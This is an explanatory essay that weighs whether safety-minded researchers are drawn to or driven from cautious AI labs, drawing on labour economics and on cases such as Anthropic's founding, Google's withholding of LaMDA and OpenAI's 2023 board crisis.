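# Do Safety-Minded Researchers Move Toward Cautious AI Labs or Away From Them?

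## The talent argument against slowing down, and the opposite claim

A small number of companies, often called labs, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind makes Gemini, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes Claude. Many employees at these labs believe that more powerful models could do enormous harm, up to the loss of human control over AI, and that the labs may need to slow down. A common objection is that a lab that slows down will lose its best people to labs that don't. Some observers argue the opposite, that caution helps a lab recruit because many of the people it most wants to hire are worried about the risks.

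### Talent flight

The objection has four steps:

1. Few people can build a frontier model.
2. Those people can change employer quickly.
3. A lab that slows down becomes a worse place for them to work.
4. Its rivals gain what it loses, so progress continues in less careful hands.

There is good support for the claim that top researchers are scarce. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the best researchers as in extraordinarily short supply, and reports that bidding in 2025 pushed pay packages for a few of them into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Researchers who change jobs quickly are also easy to find. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a *New York* magazine feature.

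*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a 2023 forum post, explains why slowing down would drive such people out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) A pause most affects the employees who train frontier models. Their projects stop, and managers have to find them other work or let them go. These employees also tend to have high status and long service, so they can take colleagues with them when they leave. Their inside knowledge and rare skills would speed up a rival. Executives who foresee this have a strong reason never to pause. The post compares the likely backlash to the one at OpenAI in 2023, after the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman.

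This argument is based on incentives and has no data behind it. The post's author admits to knowing "approximately nothing" about how labs govern themselves, and gives no count of people who left a lab because it slowed down. The author also doesn't treat the loss of talent as inevitable, and recommends early warning, a standing plan for who would do what, and paid leave for unhappy employees. Commenters added that labs should pay mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause, and should perhaps give every employee a "pause role" in advance.

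Other comments under the post question the scarcity of talent. One commenter estimated that fewer than a few thousand people had ever had access to the large computing clusters on which researchers learn this work, and expected the shortage to last only until tens of thousands more had learned it. Another pointed out that people who keep servers running or clean data can mostly do the same job whatever the servers and data are used for, which limits the problem to a fairly small group of researchers. AI may also come to do the research. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are right, losing or attracting researchers will soon matter less to a lab, which would weaken both the talent argument and the opposite claim.

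### The claim that caution recruits

Jan Leike co-led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping future AI systems under control. He resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and within the month joined Anthropic to do almost the same job. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, inferred that a lab's demonstrated commitment to safety might become increasingly important in hiring, and named Anthropic as the main beneficiary so far. Lazzaro also suggested that engineers may avoid a company they think reckless because they don't want to be blamed for what its models do, even if they don't greatly fear a catastrophe.

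By October 2026, an unnamed investor in OpenAI was telling Curi that chief executives must prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep top researchers. This is one person's opinion, though the investor has money at stake.

Leike's case is fairly easy to interpret because he changed employers but kept doing nearly the same work. But Anthropic didn't have to stop building stronger models to hire him. He chose the more careful of two companies in a race, so his case doesn't show what he, or a less worried colleague, would do if one of them dropped out.

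The two claims are also mostly about different people. A safety-minded researcher is a technical or policy worker, on any team, who gives heavy weight to how an employer handles AI risk when choosing a job. A capabilities researcher mainly works on making models more powerful. A lab that slowed down could gain safety-minded staff and lose capabilities staff at the same time, which would make both claims right.

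A capabilities researcher can also be safety-minded. Coxon did capabilities work, and left Anthropic after growing frightened of the models the company was about to train. Restraint might keep capabilities researchers if many of them are like Coxon, but if few are, the talent-flight argument holds for capabilities researchers, the group most important to it.

### What keeps a person in a job

A simple condition covers both claims. A person stays at a lab if

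cash pay + expected equity value + mission premium > best outside offer.

Equity means shares in the company, whose value depends on how well people expect it to do. The mission premium is the pay a person would give up to work at a lab whose aims they share. Suppose a researcher earns $1 million a year in cash and expects shares worth another $2 million, and a rival offers $4 million in all. The researcher stays if the mission is worth more than $1 million a year to them. If the rival offered $40 million, the mission would have to be worth more than $37 million, and far fewer people must value it that highly.

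A researcher whose mission is to build the strongest model in the world, rather than to make AI safe, also has a mission premium, and a lab may eliminate it by slowing down. The premium can also be negative. *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) uses a condition of nearly the same form, in which a worker accepts a job if the wage, minus the cost of effort and a penalty for how immoral the work seems, at least matches the alternative. The penalty varies from person to person. Under this condition, safety-minded researchers might leave a lab they consider reckless even if they aren't especially fond of the one they join.

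In 2005 the economists Besley and Ghatak, in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, worked out what happens when workers of this kind can choose among employers. In their model an employer hires one worker for a project, and the probability of success equals the worker's effort, *e*, which costs the worker *e*²/2. Success brings the worker a bonus, *b*, and also a private satisfaction, θ. That satisfaction is large if worker and employer share a mission, smaller if their missions differ, and zero if either cares only about money. The worker's best choice is *e* = *b* + θ. When outside offers are good enough to matter, the employer must pay

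*b* = √(2(*u* − *w*)) − θ,

where *u* is the value of the worker's best alternative and *w* is a guaranteed minimum wage. (Put *e* = *b* + θ into the worker's payoff and it reduces to *w* + *e*²/2; set that equal to *u* and solve for *b*.) The outside market sets the pay, and the employer gets a discount exactly as large as the worker's motivation.

An example with invented numbers shows how this sorts people. Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer, *w* is zero, and the outside option is worth 0.18. A worker who shares the mission, with θ at 0.3, needs a bonus of 0.3, while a worker with a different mission, with θ at 0.1, needs 0.5. The employer can afford either. If rivals bid the outside option up to 0.32, the bonuses rise to 0.5 and 0.7. Since 0.7 is more than success is worth, the employer can keep only the worker who shares the mission. Besley and Ghatak prove more generally that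 an arrangement is stable only if workers are matched with employers of the same type, because otherwise some worker and some employer could both do better by matching with each other.

The model predicts that safety-minded researchers will gather at the lab they believe to be cautious, and will cost that lab less than they would cost its rivals. It also predicts that people with other aims will gather elsewhere. Because Besley and Ghatak assume that all workers are equally able, their result can't show which lab ends up with the better researchers.

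The paper also warns managers that staff who joined for a mission lose motivation when somebody imposes a different one. Matching staff closely to a mission therefore makes an organization more productive but also harder to change. An AI lab would face this problem if it paused after filling its staff with people who came to build the strongest model, or if it recruited people on its caution and then abandoned it.

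### How much pay people have given up

Studies of other workers offer some evidence on whether the ablest people care most about mission, though none concerns AI labs. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, ran two experiments on online job markets, telling randomly chosen workers about the employer's social responsibility. On Elance, where a typical job paid hundreds of dollars, workers who read the message bid 44% less for the same job. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where tasks rarely pay more than a dollar, the average effect was marginal, but the best performers gave up the extra pay they otherwise demanded. Survey answers suggest that the Mechanical Turk workers took the message as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly. Some of the apparent willingness to accept less pay for a mission may therefore be self-interest. A 44% discount on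 a short freelance job is also weak evidence about how someone would choose between offers worth millions.

Studies of scientists are more directly relevant. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates how they would trade pay against the freedom to publish their research. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price, while over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without any extra pay. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who trained at top institutions, put a higher price on publishing, which fits Burbano's finding about the best performers. But these candidates were more expensive to hire than others, even for a firm that let them publish. A lab with an attractive mission might therefore hire top researchers for less than they would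 otherwise demand, but they would still be expensive, and a rival with enough money could outbid it.

Sauermann and Roach surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists for *The Price of Silence* and concluded that firms are unlikely to recruit top scientists without letting them publish. They also questioned what it means when a scientist accepts lower pay in order to publish. The scientist may be doing so because publications lead to a better job later, and is then likely to leave when that job appears. Someone might join a cautious lab for a similar reason.

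Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that PhD students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources, and had a weaker taste for science, than those who preferred academic careers. Frontier labs offer more money and computing power than anyone else, so their current staff may be unusually sensitive to losing either. This is another reason not to apply averages to AI companies.

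Work by Schneider and his co-authors bears on whether people leave even when leaving changes nothing. In one of their laboratory experiments, the number of hires was fixed, so a worker who refused an immoral job prevented no harm, while a worker who took it could pay to reduce the harm. Anyone who cared only about consequences had reason to take the job, but morally motivated workers still tended to stay away. The thought that a worse person will replace them evidently doesn't keep everyone in a job. Surprisingly, workers in immoral jobs reduced harm more often than workers in moral jobs increased the benefit, so sorting by conscience doesn't automatically leave harmful workplaces to people who will do nothing about the harm.

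### Reputation, restraint and a pause

People on both sides of the argument tend to confuse three situations that affect the stay condition differently. A cautious lab is one that prospective staff see as more careful than its rivals. People dispute this reputation, and a lab can have it while growing as fast as any other. Restraint is a decision to forgo or delay a release, a contract or a training run because of risk, and the lab may give up a great deal or very little by it. In a pause, a developer stops all work on stronger models.

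*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, October 2026) reviews the filing Anthropic prepared for selling shares to the public. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and will not slow the frontier on its own. Mowshowitz also notes an $80 billion paper loss, which arose because the company's stock had gone up. Employees who held that stock had a strong financial reason to stay, whatever they thought of the mission, so a count of who stayed can't show how many stayed for the mission.

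A pause would remove that financial reason, or at least weaken it. The essay *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes telling each new employee that the company's default plan is to pause at some point, and that the value of their equity "might tank" when it does. Anyone who joined on those terms would have shown that they were willing to lose money, which a job at a lab with a careful image doesn't require.

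The effect of a pause on where researchers work also depends on who else stops. In a unilateral pause, one developer stops while its rivals continue, and researchers can still take jobs at those rivals. In a coordinated pause, several leading developers stop or slow together, by agreement or under law, so a researcher who wants to keep building stronger models has fewer places to go. *Pacing the Frontier* says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing the whole frontier.

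### Where leavers go, and what would count as evidence

Someone who quits a lab can join a more cautious lab, join a less cautious one, or leave the labs altogether. Leike took the first route, but the talent-flight argument holds only if people take the second. Liu (2026) reported in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练* that Josh Engels of Google DeepMind and Joe Benton of Anthropic left in September 2026 for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Engels had turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Lazzaro had earlier named the US government as another possible destination, one that can't match private salaries and would have to attract people through its mission alone.

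Moves like these fit neither claim well. DeepMind lost a researcher, but no rival lab gained one, so the last step of the talent-flight argument fails here. Anthropic's reputation did not attract Engels either.

The best evidence for talent flight would be that, after a lab slowed down at a financial cost, its capabilities researchers left for less cautious labs at a higher rate than before and than their counterparts elsewhere. The evidence would be stronger if they gave the slowdown as their reason. Steady or falling departures and easier hiring after such a slowdown would support the opposite claim, if they held for capabilities researchers as well as safety specialists. Pay would help to tell the explanations apart, because a researcher's refusal of a larger offer, counting shares, is evidence about the mission premium that a move between labs does not provide by itself. But companies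 seldom publish the offers that their staff refused. Most of the available evidence is about who moved and when, and much of it comes from years when the cautious lab was growing quickly.

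## The founding of Anthropic, 2020–2021

People who argue that caution attracts talent usually start with Anthropic's founders, who left OpenAI in the winter of 2020–2021. Most of them had helped build OpenAI's strongest models, so OpenAI lost safety-minded capabilities researchers while it was speeding up. But the founders started a competitor rather than going somewhere slower.

### Who left

On December 29, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. Amodei had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3, the language models that led to ChatGPT, and had set the lab's research direction with its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. A "handful" of colleagues were going with him to start a project that would probably focus "less on product development and more on research".

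In an interview published by McDowell (2026), Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, recalled that seven people left first and others joined them shortly afterwards. The seven became Anthropic's co-founders. All of them except Dario and Daniela had reported to one or both of the siblings.

| Co-founder | Work at OpenAI |
| --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Vice president of research |
| Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy |
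| Jack Clark | Policy director |
| Tom Brown | First author of the GPT-3 paper |
| Jared Kaplan | Part-time researcher; led the work on scaling laws |
| Sam McCandlish | Researcher on scaling laws |
| Chris Olah | Led research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model |

Ben Mann and Tom Henighan, who had also worked on GPT-3, left at about the same time. Nicholas Joseph apparently followed in January 2021 and Amanda Askell in February. Keach Hagey and Berber Jin of the *Wall Street Journal*, in an account that To Vima republished, reported that the two siblings and nearly a dozen others left in all.

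OpenAI's announcement doesn't include team sizes, but author lists give a rough idea of the loss. Five of the ten people who wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws left that winter, as did at least eight of the 31 who wrote the GPT-3 paper. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model improves as its size, training data and computing power increase.

Paul Christiano, who led another OpenAI group working on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), also announced in early 2021 that he was leaving, though he didn't join Anthropic's staff. Some observers wondered what alignment research OpenAI had left, but it had recently hired Jan Leike to lead that work. Leike would leave for Anthropic in 2024. So at least one prominent safety researcher joined the supposedly careless lab at about the time others were leaving it.

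### The founders' reasons

The parting was friendly in public. Dario Amodei told coworkers that they all shared the goal of safe artificial general intelligence, and Altman said he looked forward to a "collaborative relationship" for years to come.

In an interview for Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), Amodei described a group who believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. He said they trusted one another and wanted to work together. He made no complaint about Altman in that interview, but his explanation has grown harsher since.

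A year later, Amodei addressed the usual explanations on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). He said it was false that the group left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, though he granted that there was a lot of discussion about how to do the deal. He also denied that they objected to selling AI. They had built GPT-3, the model behind OpenAI's first commercial product, and he had been involved in commercializing it. He said the disagreement was about how to bring powerful AI into the world cautiously and honestly.

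By 2025 Dario Amodei was talking mainly about trust when he explained why he left OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he said that people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases, even though he led the GPT-3 project, and that he couldn't work for "someone whose motivations are not sincere". In Bloomberg Originals' *The Real Reason Anthropic's CEO Walked Away From Sam Altman* (2026), he says that the two sides disagreed about safety, but that this "alone is not sufficient to leave", since people at Anthropic disagree with him as well. He says dishonesty made it so hard to stay. Tech Brew reports that he wrote in his private notes, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself."

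Daniela Amodei gives a gentler account. She says the founders were "running towards something", a company that put safety and responsibility first, and that building one was easier than pursuing that vision where they were.

Journalists have added motives that the founders don't volunteer. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* agrees that safety was a real point of dispute but argues that the split was also about power. She writes that Altman had already settled his plans for the Microsoft deal and GPT-3's release but let opponents believe they had a say. This makes Amodei's denial easier to understand, because the deal could have been a major reason to distrust Altman even if nobody left because of its terms.

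Hagey and Jin describe years of quarrels, many of them over status. In 2017 Amodei considered quitting after Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder, suggested selling advanced AI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. He later fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project, felt he got too little credit, and was angry to learn that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In early 2020, in a meeting that ended in shouting, Altman accused the siblings of organizing complaints about him to the board.

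When Altman came to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, Amodei said he would do so only if he reported directly to the board and did not have to work with Brockman. Neither condition required OpenAI to slow down. Amodei did want a different kind of company, and in his last weeks at OpenAI he wrote a memo arguing that the ideal mix was 75% "public good" company, doing safety research and addressing the wider effects of AI, and 25% market company. But if Altman had accepted both conditions, Amodei might have stayed at a lab moving at the same speed.

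These accounts could all be true. But the later ones come from the head of a rival that, To Vima reports, presents itself as the "healthy alternative" to other AI companies, and the friendly statements of 2020 come from people who had good reason to avoid a public fight. If distrust was the main cause, a cautious lab with a distrusted leader could lose staff in much the same way. It is therefore hard to draw a general rule from this case about how much caution, by itself, attracts people.

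### What they gave up and what they gained

Anthropic's founders gave up senior posts at OpenAI, then the leading lab in language models, and access to its computers. Microsoft had supplied OpenAI with a machine containing 10,000 of the most powerful AI chips of the time. Not long before, a project that used a few dozen chips had counted as large. Anthropic had to raise money for its own computers. Its first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million from investors who included wealthy supporters of AI safety.

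In return, the seven founders got control and shares. They split the founders' stock almost equally, which is unusual. After Anthropic went public in November 2026, each held between 237 and 241 million shares, worth about $20 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*. Each also sold about $280 million worth of shares in the offering. Together they control 50.1% of the shareholder vote.

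All seven founders have pledged 80% of their stock to philanthropy. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that a founder could give away 98% of the stock they held at the offering and still help decide how the group votes. A founder who kept the pledge would have about $4 billion left at the November price.

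Nobody could have counted on those sums in 2021, so they don't show that the founders left for the money. But the founders' choice doesn't help much in estimating the mission premium, because they traded jobs under a boss they distrusted for ownership of a company, and someone who cared nothing about safety might have done the same. The people who joined later as ordinary employees are better evidence, because an employee who moves between labs trades one salary and small block of shares for another.

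The timing also makes it hard to use the founders as evidence about a pause. Hao quotes one of those who left, who explained that scaling laws implied ever larger training costs, so "if we wanted to leave and do something, we're on a clock". They hurried because they might soon be unable to afford to train a competitive model. At OpenAI, Amodei had argued for scaling up to GPT-3 as fast as possible but not releasing it immediately, while some colleagues wanted to scale more gradually.

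The case supports the fairly narrow claim that safety-minded people, including some leading capabilities researchers, will leave a lab whose leaders they distrust if they can do the same work elsewhere. It doesn't show that they would stay at a lab that stopped doing that work. OpenAI hadn't slowed down, but the case still gives some support to the talent-flight argument, because about a dozen people were able to take what they knew about frontier models out of the leading lab and use it to build a serious rival.

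### Did the split speed up the race?

Many people in the AI safety movement welcomed Anthropic, recommended it to engineers and invested in it. Others came to think that its founders had accelerated what they feared. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is now losing allies in the movement.

The critics' case begins before the split, with the scaling-laws paper, which showed every competitor that bigger models would be predictably better. After OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, researchers at Google and Meta pressed for the resources to build something similar, and DeepMind put more of its own resources into language models. The split then created another company trying to build the strongest model. In 2023 Anthropic was telling investors that it needed to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than any then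 available. It was also early to offer new abilities. In July 2023 it offered a model that could take in about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times what ChatGPT could handle, and in October 2024 it released one that could operate a computer. Hao concludes that Anthropic came to differ from OpenAI in style and not in substance.

Some of this criticism now comes from former staff. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that the company first doubted whether it should do capabilities research, then meant to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and finally came to see pushing forward as desirable.

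The founders' main reply is that safety researchers need strong models to work on. Amodei made this argument while still at OpenAI. One of his teams had developed a training method in which people compare pairs of attempts at a task and the AI learns to produce the kind they prefer. The team first used it to teach a simulated figure to do backflips. To apply it to anything resembling human values, they needed a model that could hold a conversation, and GPT-1 couldn't. In 2023 Anthropic similarly justified its capabilities work by saying that it produced the models its alignment researchers studied. It said it generally didn't publish this work, to avoid speeding up the field.

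The founders can also point to an early case of restraint. Anthropic trained a first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and didn't release it to the public. According to Singh, in *Anthropic*, the founders were afraid of starting a race, but OpenAI started one that November by releasing ChatGPT.

Much of the critics' evidence is about GPT-3, which the founders built at OpenAI, so it isn't an effect of their leaving, though it may be a fair complaint about them. By Hao's own account, Google's leaders also held back until they were alarmed by ChatGPT, which OpenAI released after the founders had left. The split can only have caused what happened afterwards, and its effect has to be judged against a world in which the founders stayed and put the same skill into OpenAI's models. Rivals probably push each other harder than one lab would push itself, so the critics are likely right about the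 direction of the effect, but its size is unknown.

The founders' reply is also incomplete, because the need for strong models explains why a safety-minded lab would want to be close to the frontier but not why it should be first with a new ability.

### The race to the top in hiring

Amodei's other answer is that a successful lab can change how its rivals behave. He calls this the "race to the top", and hiring is supposed to be one way it works. His example in the Lex Fridman Podcast interview is interpretability. Anthropic put Olah and one of its earliest teams on it, although it had no commercial use for three or four years. The work often attracted recruits, and Amodei would tell them, "The other places you didn't go, tell them why you came here." He says other companies soon had interpretability teams too.

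When rivals copy a lab in this way, it loses the advantage that led them to copy it. Amodei accepts this, and says that Anthropic then has to come up with something new. If the race to the top worked perfectly, moves between labs would tend to even out. A lab that wins researchers from its rivals year after year must be offering something they haven't copied, or something they can't copy, such as fast-rising shares.

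There is little evidence that rivals copied Anthropic to keep staff. When Amodei describes other companies taking up interpretability, he names no company and no candidate that one lost. OpenAI would be a poor example, since Olah worked on interpretability there before Anthropic existed, and any later team would partly be replacing what it had lost. Amodei gives other motives, saying that some companies were inspired by the research and some didn't want to look less responsible than Anthropic. The field also remained small. In the same interview, he guessed that about 100 people were working on this kind of interpretability.

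Responsible scaling policies are a better example, at least on timing. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, pledging not to release models above certain capability levels until it had strong enough safeguards. By the end of that year, OpenAI had a Preparedness team to track and reduce catastrophic risks. Dario Amodei says that people at other companies reacted to Anthropic's policy by pushing for something similar where they worked. Those people influenced their employers by staying and arguing. Perhaps the employers listened because they feared losing them, but the order of events can't show that, and customers may have mattered more. Daniela Amodei says that businesses, which provide most of Anthropic's revenue, don't want unpredictable models.

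Rivals competing for recruits may need to copy only what recruits can see from outside. Safety had always been part of OpenAI's message, and Amodei worked there for nearly five years before deciding that its leaders didn't mean it, though he believes that researchers are sophisticated and look at substance. In the same interview, he complained about safety as "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

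OpenAI's later conduct doesn't suggest that the copying was substantial. It moved the first head of the Preparedness team to other work in July 2024, and his successor later left the role. According to Tech Brew, when the *New Yorker* asked in 2026 to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from wiping out humanity), a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." One representative's remark is weak evidence of what a large lab's researchers do, but a company that had taken up such work to win recruits would presumably want people to know about it.

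## Two cases cited on the other side: Google in 2021 and OpenAI in 2023

People who doubt that caution attracts talent cite two cases. In 2021 Google lost two researchers after it refused to release their chatbot. In November 2023 almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit after its board fired Sam Altman. Google did hold back, but only on a release, and the usual account is about just two people. The OpenAI case involved hundreds of employees, but it is much less clear that anyone had asked them to slow down.

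### The chatbot Google kept back

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer who worked on YouTube, began building a chatbot as a side project in about 2018. The chatbot, originally named Meena, learned from 40 billion words of social-media conversation. Noam Shazeer, who had worked at Google since 2000, later joined the project. He had helped invent the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, LaMDA could debate philosophy and make up puns about cows and horses, and its technology was more powerful than anything else then available.

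The two researchers pushed Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot. They also tried to get it into Google Assistant, which had more than 500 million monthly users, and later asked for a public demonstration. Google experimented with LaMDA inside Assistant, but executives would not show it to the public. When the pair prepared to leave, chief executive Sundar Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters. Shazeer said afterwards that they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

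Google's official reason was safety. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, recalled that the company's leaders rejected even a limited release because the chatbot didn't meet Google's principles on safety and fairness. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) reports that Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, gave a similar explanation in court in 2023. He said releasing the technology was not yet responsible because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity". Those concerns were about false and offensive answers, not about losing control of AI, but they were reasonable. In 2016 Microsoft had to withdraw a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

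Google was also concerned about its reputation. Current and former employees told Fox Business that years of public disputes over AI had made executives wary of demonstrations. An incident after the pair left is consistent with this. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, the company considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea when his claim that the program was sentient caused a controversy inside the company. Google said his concerns had no merit, so in its own view the program had not become more dangerous.

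The least flattering explanation for Google's delay is commercial. Most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2022 came from search advertising, and a chatbot that answers questions directly might damage that business. The US Justice Department, which was suing Google over its dominance in search, argued that the company had held the technology back to protect its monopoly. In the newspaper article *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman made a similar argument, saying that Google's leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams". Both sides in the lawsuit had a stake in how the delay was explained, since the government needed to show that Google had harmed consumers and Google needed an innocent reason for waiting.

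Google's next actions are better evidence than what either side said in court. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by February 2023 Google had announced Bard, a chatbot based partly on the technology that Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on. Google said it had made LaMDA safer and more accurate over the years, but tools built on it still invented restaurants, and the company admitted it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The risk of false answers remained, but Google now had much more to lose by waiting. Some of the people who objected on safety grounds were probably sincere, but their objection prevailed only while waiting did Google little harm.

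Holding the chatbot back doesn't seem to have won Google much credit with people who worried about such systems either. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at the company, said that Google fired her in late 2020 because she refused to retract a paper on the risks of programs like LaMDA and then complained to colleagues. Google denied firing her and said the research was not rigorous enough. Within about a year, the company lost a leading critic of this technology and two of the people who built it.

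### Shazeer's return and second departure

Investors put $150 million into Character.AI at a valuation of $1 billion, and millions of people signed up. Then larger rivals entered its market and, as Huang reported, its early lead shrank.

*Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (Dey and Cai, 2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back Shazeer and a team of his researchers. Google made him co-leader of Gemini, and observers gave him much of the credit when Gemini narrowed the gap with ChatGPT. The $2.7 billion is a poor estimate of what refusing to release the chatbot cost Google, though it is the closest one available. It paid for a whole team, and it leaves out whatever Google lost by letting ChatGPT come first.

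On June 17, 2026, less than two years after returning, Shazeer announced that he was leaving again, this time for OpenAI. He called the decision difficult and said he was proud of his colleagues (Moyo, 2026, *OpenAI hires Google AI chief Noam Shazeer*). Altman replied that he had wanted to work with Shazeer since OpenAI began, and that it had taken 10 years.

Shazeer gave no sign that Google was holding him back this time. The company was on track to spend $190 billion that year, largely because of AI, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026). Other explanations are available:

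- **The work.** At OpenAI Shazeer was to look for new model designs and develop the Transformer further, according to 龙, in *谷歌天才研究员Shazeer跳槽OpenAI，被誉为“Transformer之父”*.
- **Colleagues.** The same article says that his online posts had caused friction with some people at Google DeepMind.
- **Shares.** OpenAI had just filed confidentially to go public, at an estimated value of between $852 billion and $1 trillion, as IBTimes UK's *Who Is Noam Shazeer?* reports.

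An opinion piece, 钛媒体's *三天内连失两位传奇* (2026), puts most weight on the shares and on Google's dependence on advertising. It argues that stock in a company about to go public can multiply in value, while Google, already worth more than $2 trillion, can't offer similar growth. The piece has no evidence from Shazeer about his motives, but its argument also fits the departure of John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for predicting the shapes of proteins. He left Google DeepMind for Anthropic within two days of Shazeer's announcement. OpenAI and Anthropic have very different reputations for caution, but both were about to sell shares to the public.

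Shazeer's first departure is still good evidence for part of the talent-flight argument. A leading capabilities researcher left because his employer wouldn't release his work, and he then released something similar through a company with less to lose. Early in 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who said its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises. A settlement doesn't prove those claims, but the argument predicts that the work will continue at less careful companies, and Google's more cautious reviewers had no say over what Character.AI released.

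The restriction was also mild, since Google never stopped the research. Shazeer turned down an offer from Pichai that would have let him keep improving LaMDA with Google's money and computers. Evidently, some capabilities researchers aren't satisfied with building a strong model if nobody outside the company can use it. Others must have felt differently, since Google still had enough people to turn the technology into Bard.

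He might have stayed if Google had made a smaller concession. The Meena team had asked for a limited release like that of GPT-2, which OpenAI gave to researchers before the public. Google refused that too, so the case can't show whether researchers would leave a lab that released its models slowly and in stages.

Shazeer's second departure makes his first harder to generalize from. He first left Google when it was holding his work back. He left again when it was racing to catch up and had paid a fortune to get him back. He therefore counts as a departure from both a cautious employer and an incautious one.

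### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI's business dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and he quit the same day. Three more people then quit, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023).

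Over the weekend, talks about bringing Altman back failed. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reports that on Sunday night Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, told staff that Altman would not return. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming platform Twitch. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, then hired Altman and Brockman.

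On Monday the staff published a letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. They wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgement and care for our mission and employees". According to Gulf News, they added that Microsoft had promised every OpenAI employee a job. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* reported about 500 signatures at first and more than 700 by the afternoon. By the end of the day 747 of 770 employees had signed, or 97%, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever publicly apologized for his part in the firing.

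Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, was competing with Microsoft to hire OpenAI's staff, Jones (2023) reported that Monday in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent*.

On Tuesday the three directors who opposed Altman's return were still refusing to resign, but he was back as chief executive five days after they fired him.

The staff also had money at stake that week. The investment firm Thrive Capital, possibly along with others, had offered to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close in early December, and the buyers had not yet paid. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned.

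### Whether the staff were rejecting restraint

People understandably cite this case against slowing down. The board, whose duty was to the nonprofit's mission, removed Altman, who had made OpenAI a commercial success. Sutskever, who voted with the majority, also led safety work with Jan Leike. Nearly everyone else in the company sided with Altman, and the board lost. If employees will oppose a board over one executive, they might do at least as much if a board cancels their projects.

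But the board didn't cancel any projects. It announced no delayed release, no abandoned training run and no change of pace. Its stated reason was Altman's honesty, and former insiders gave the same reason under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, took the company to court over its conversion to a for-profit business. (The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) records.)

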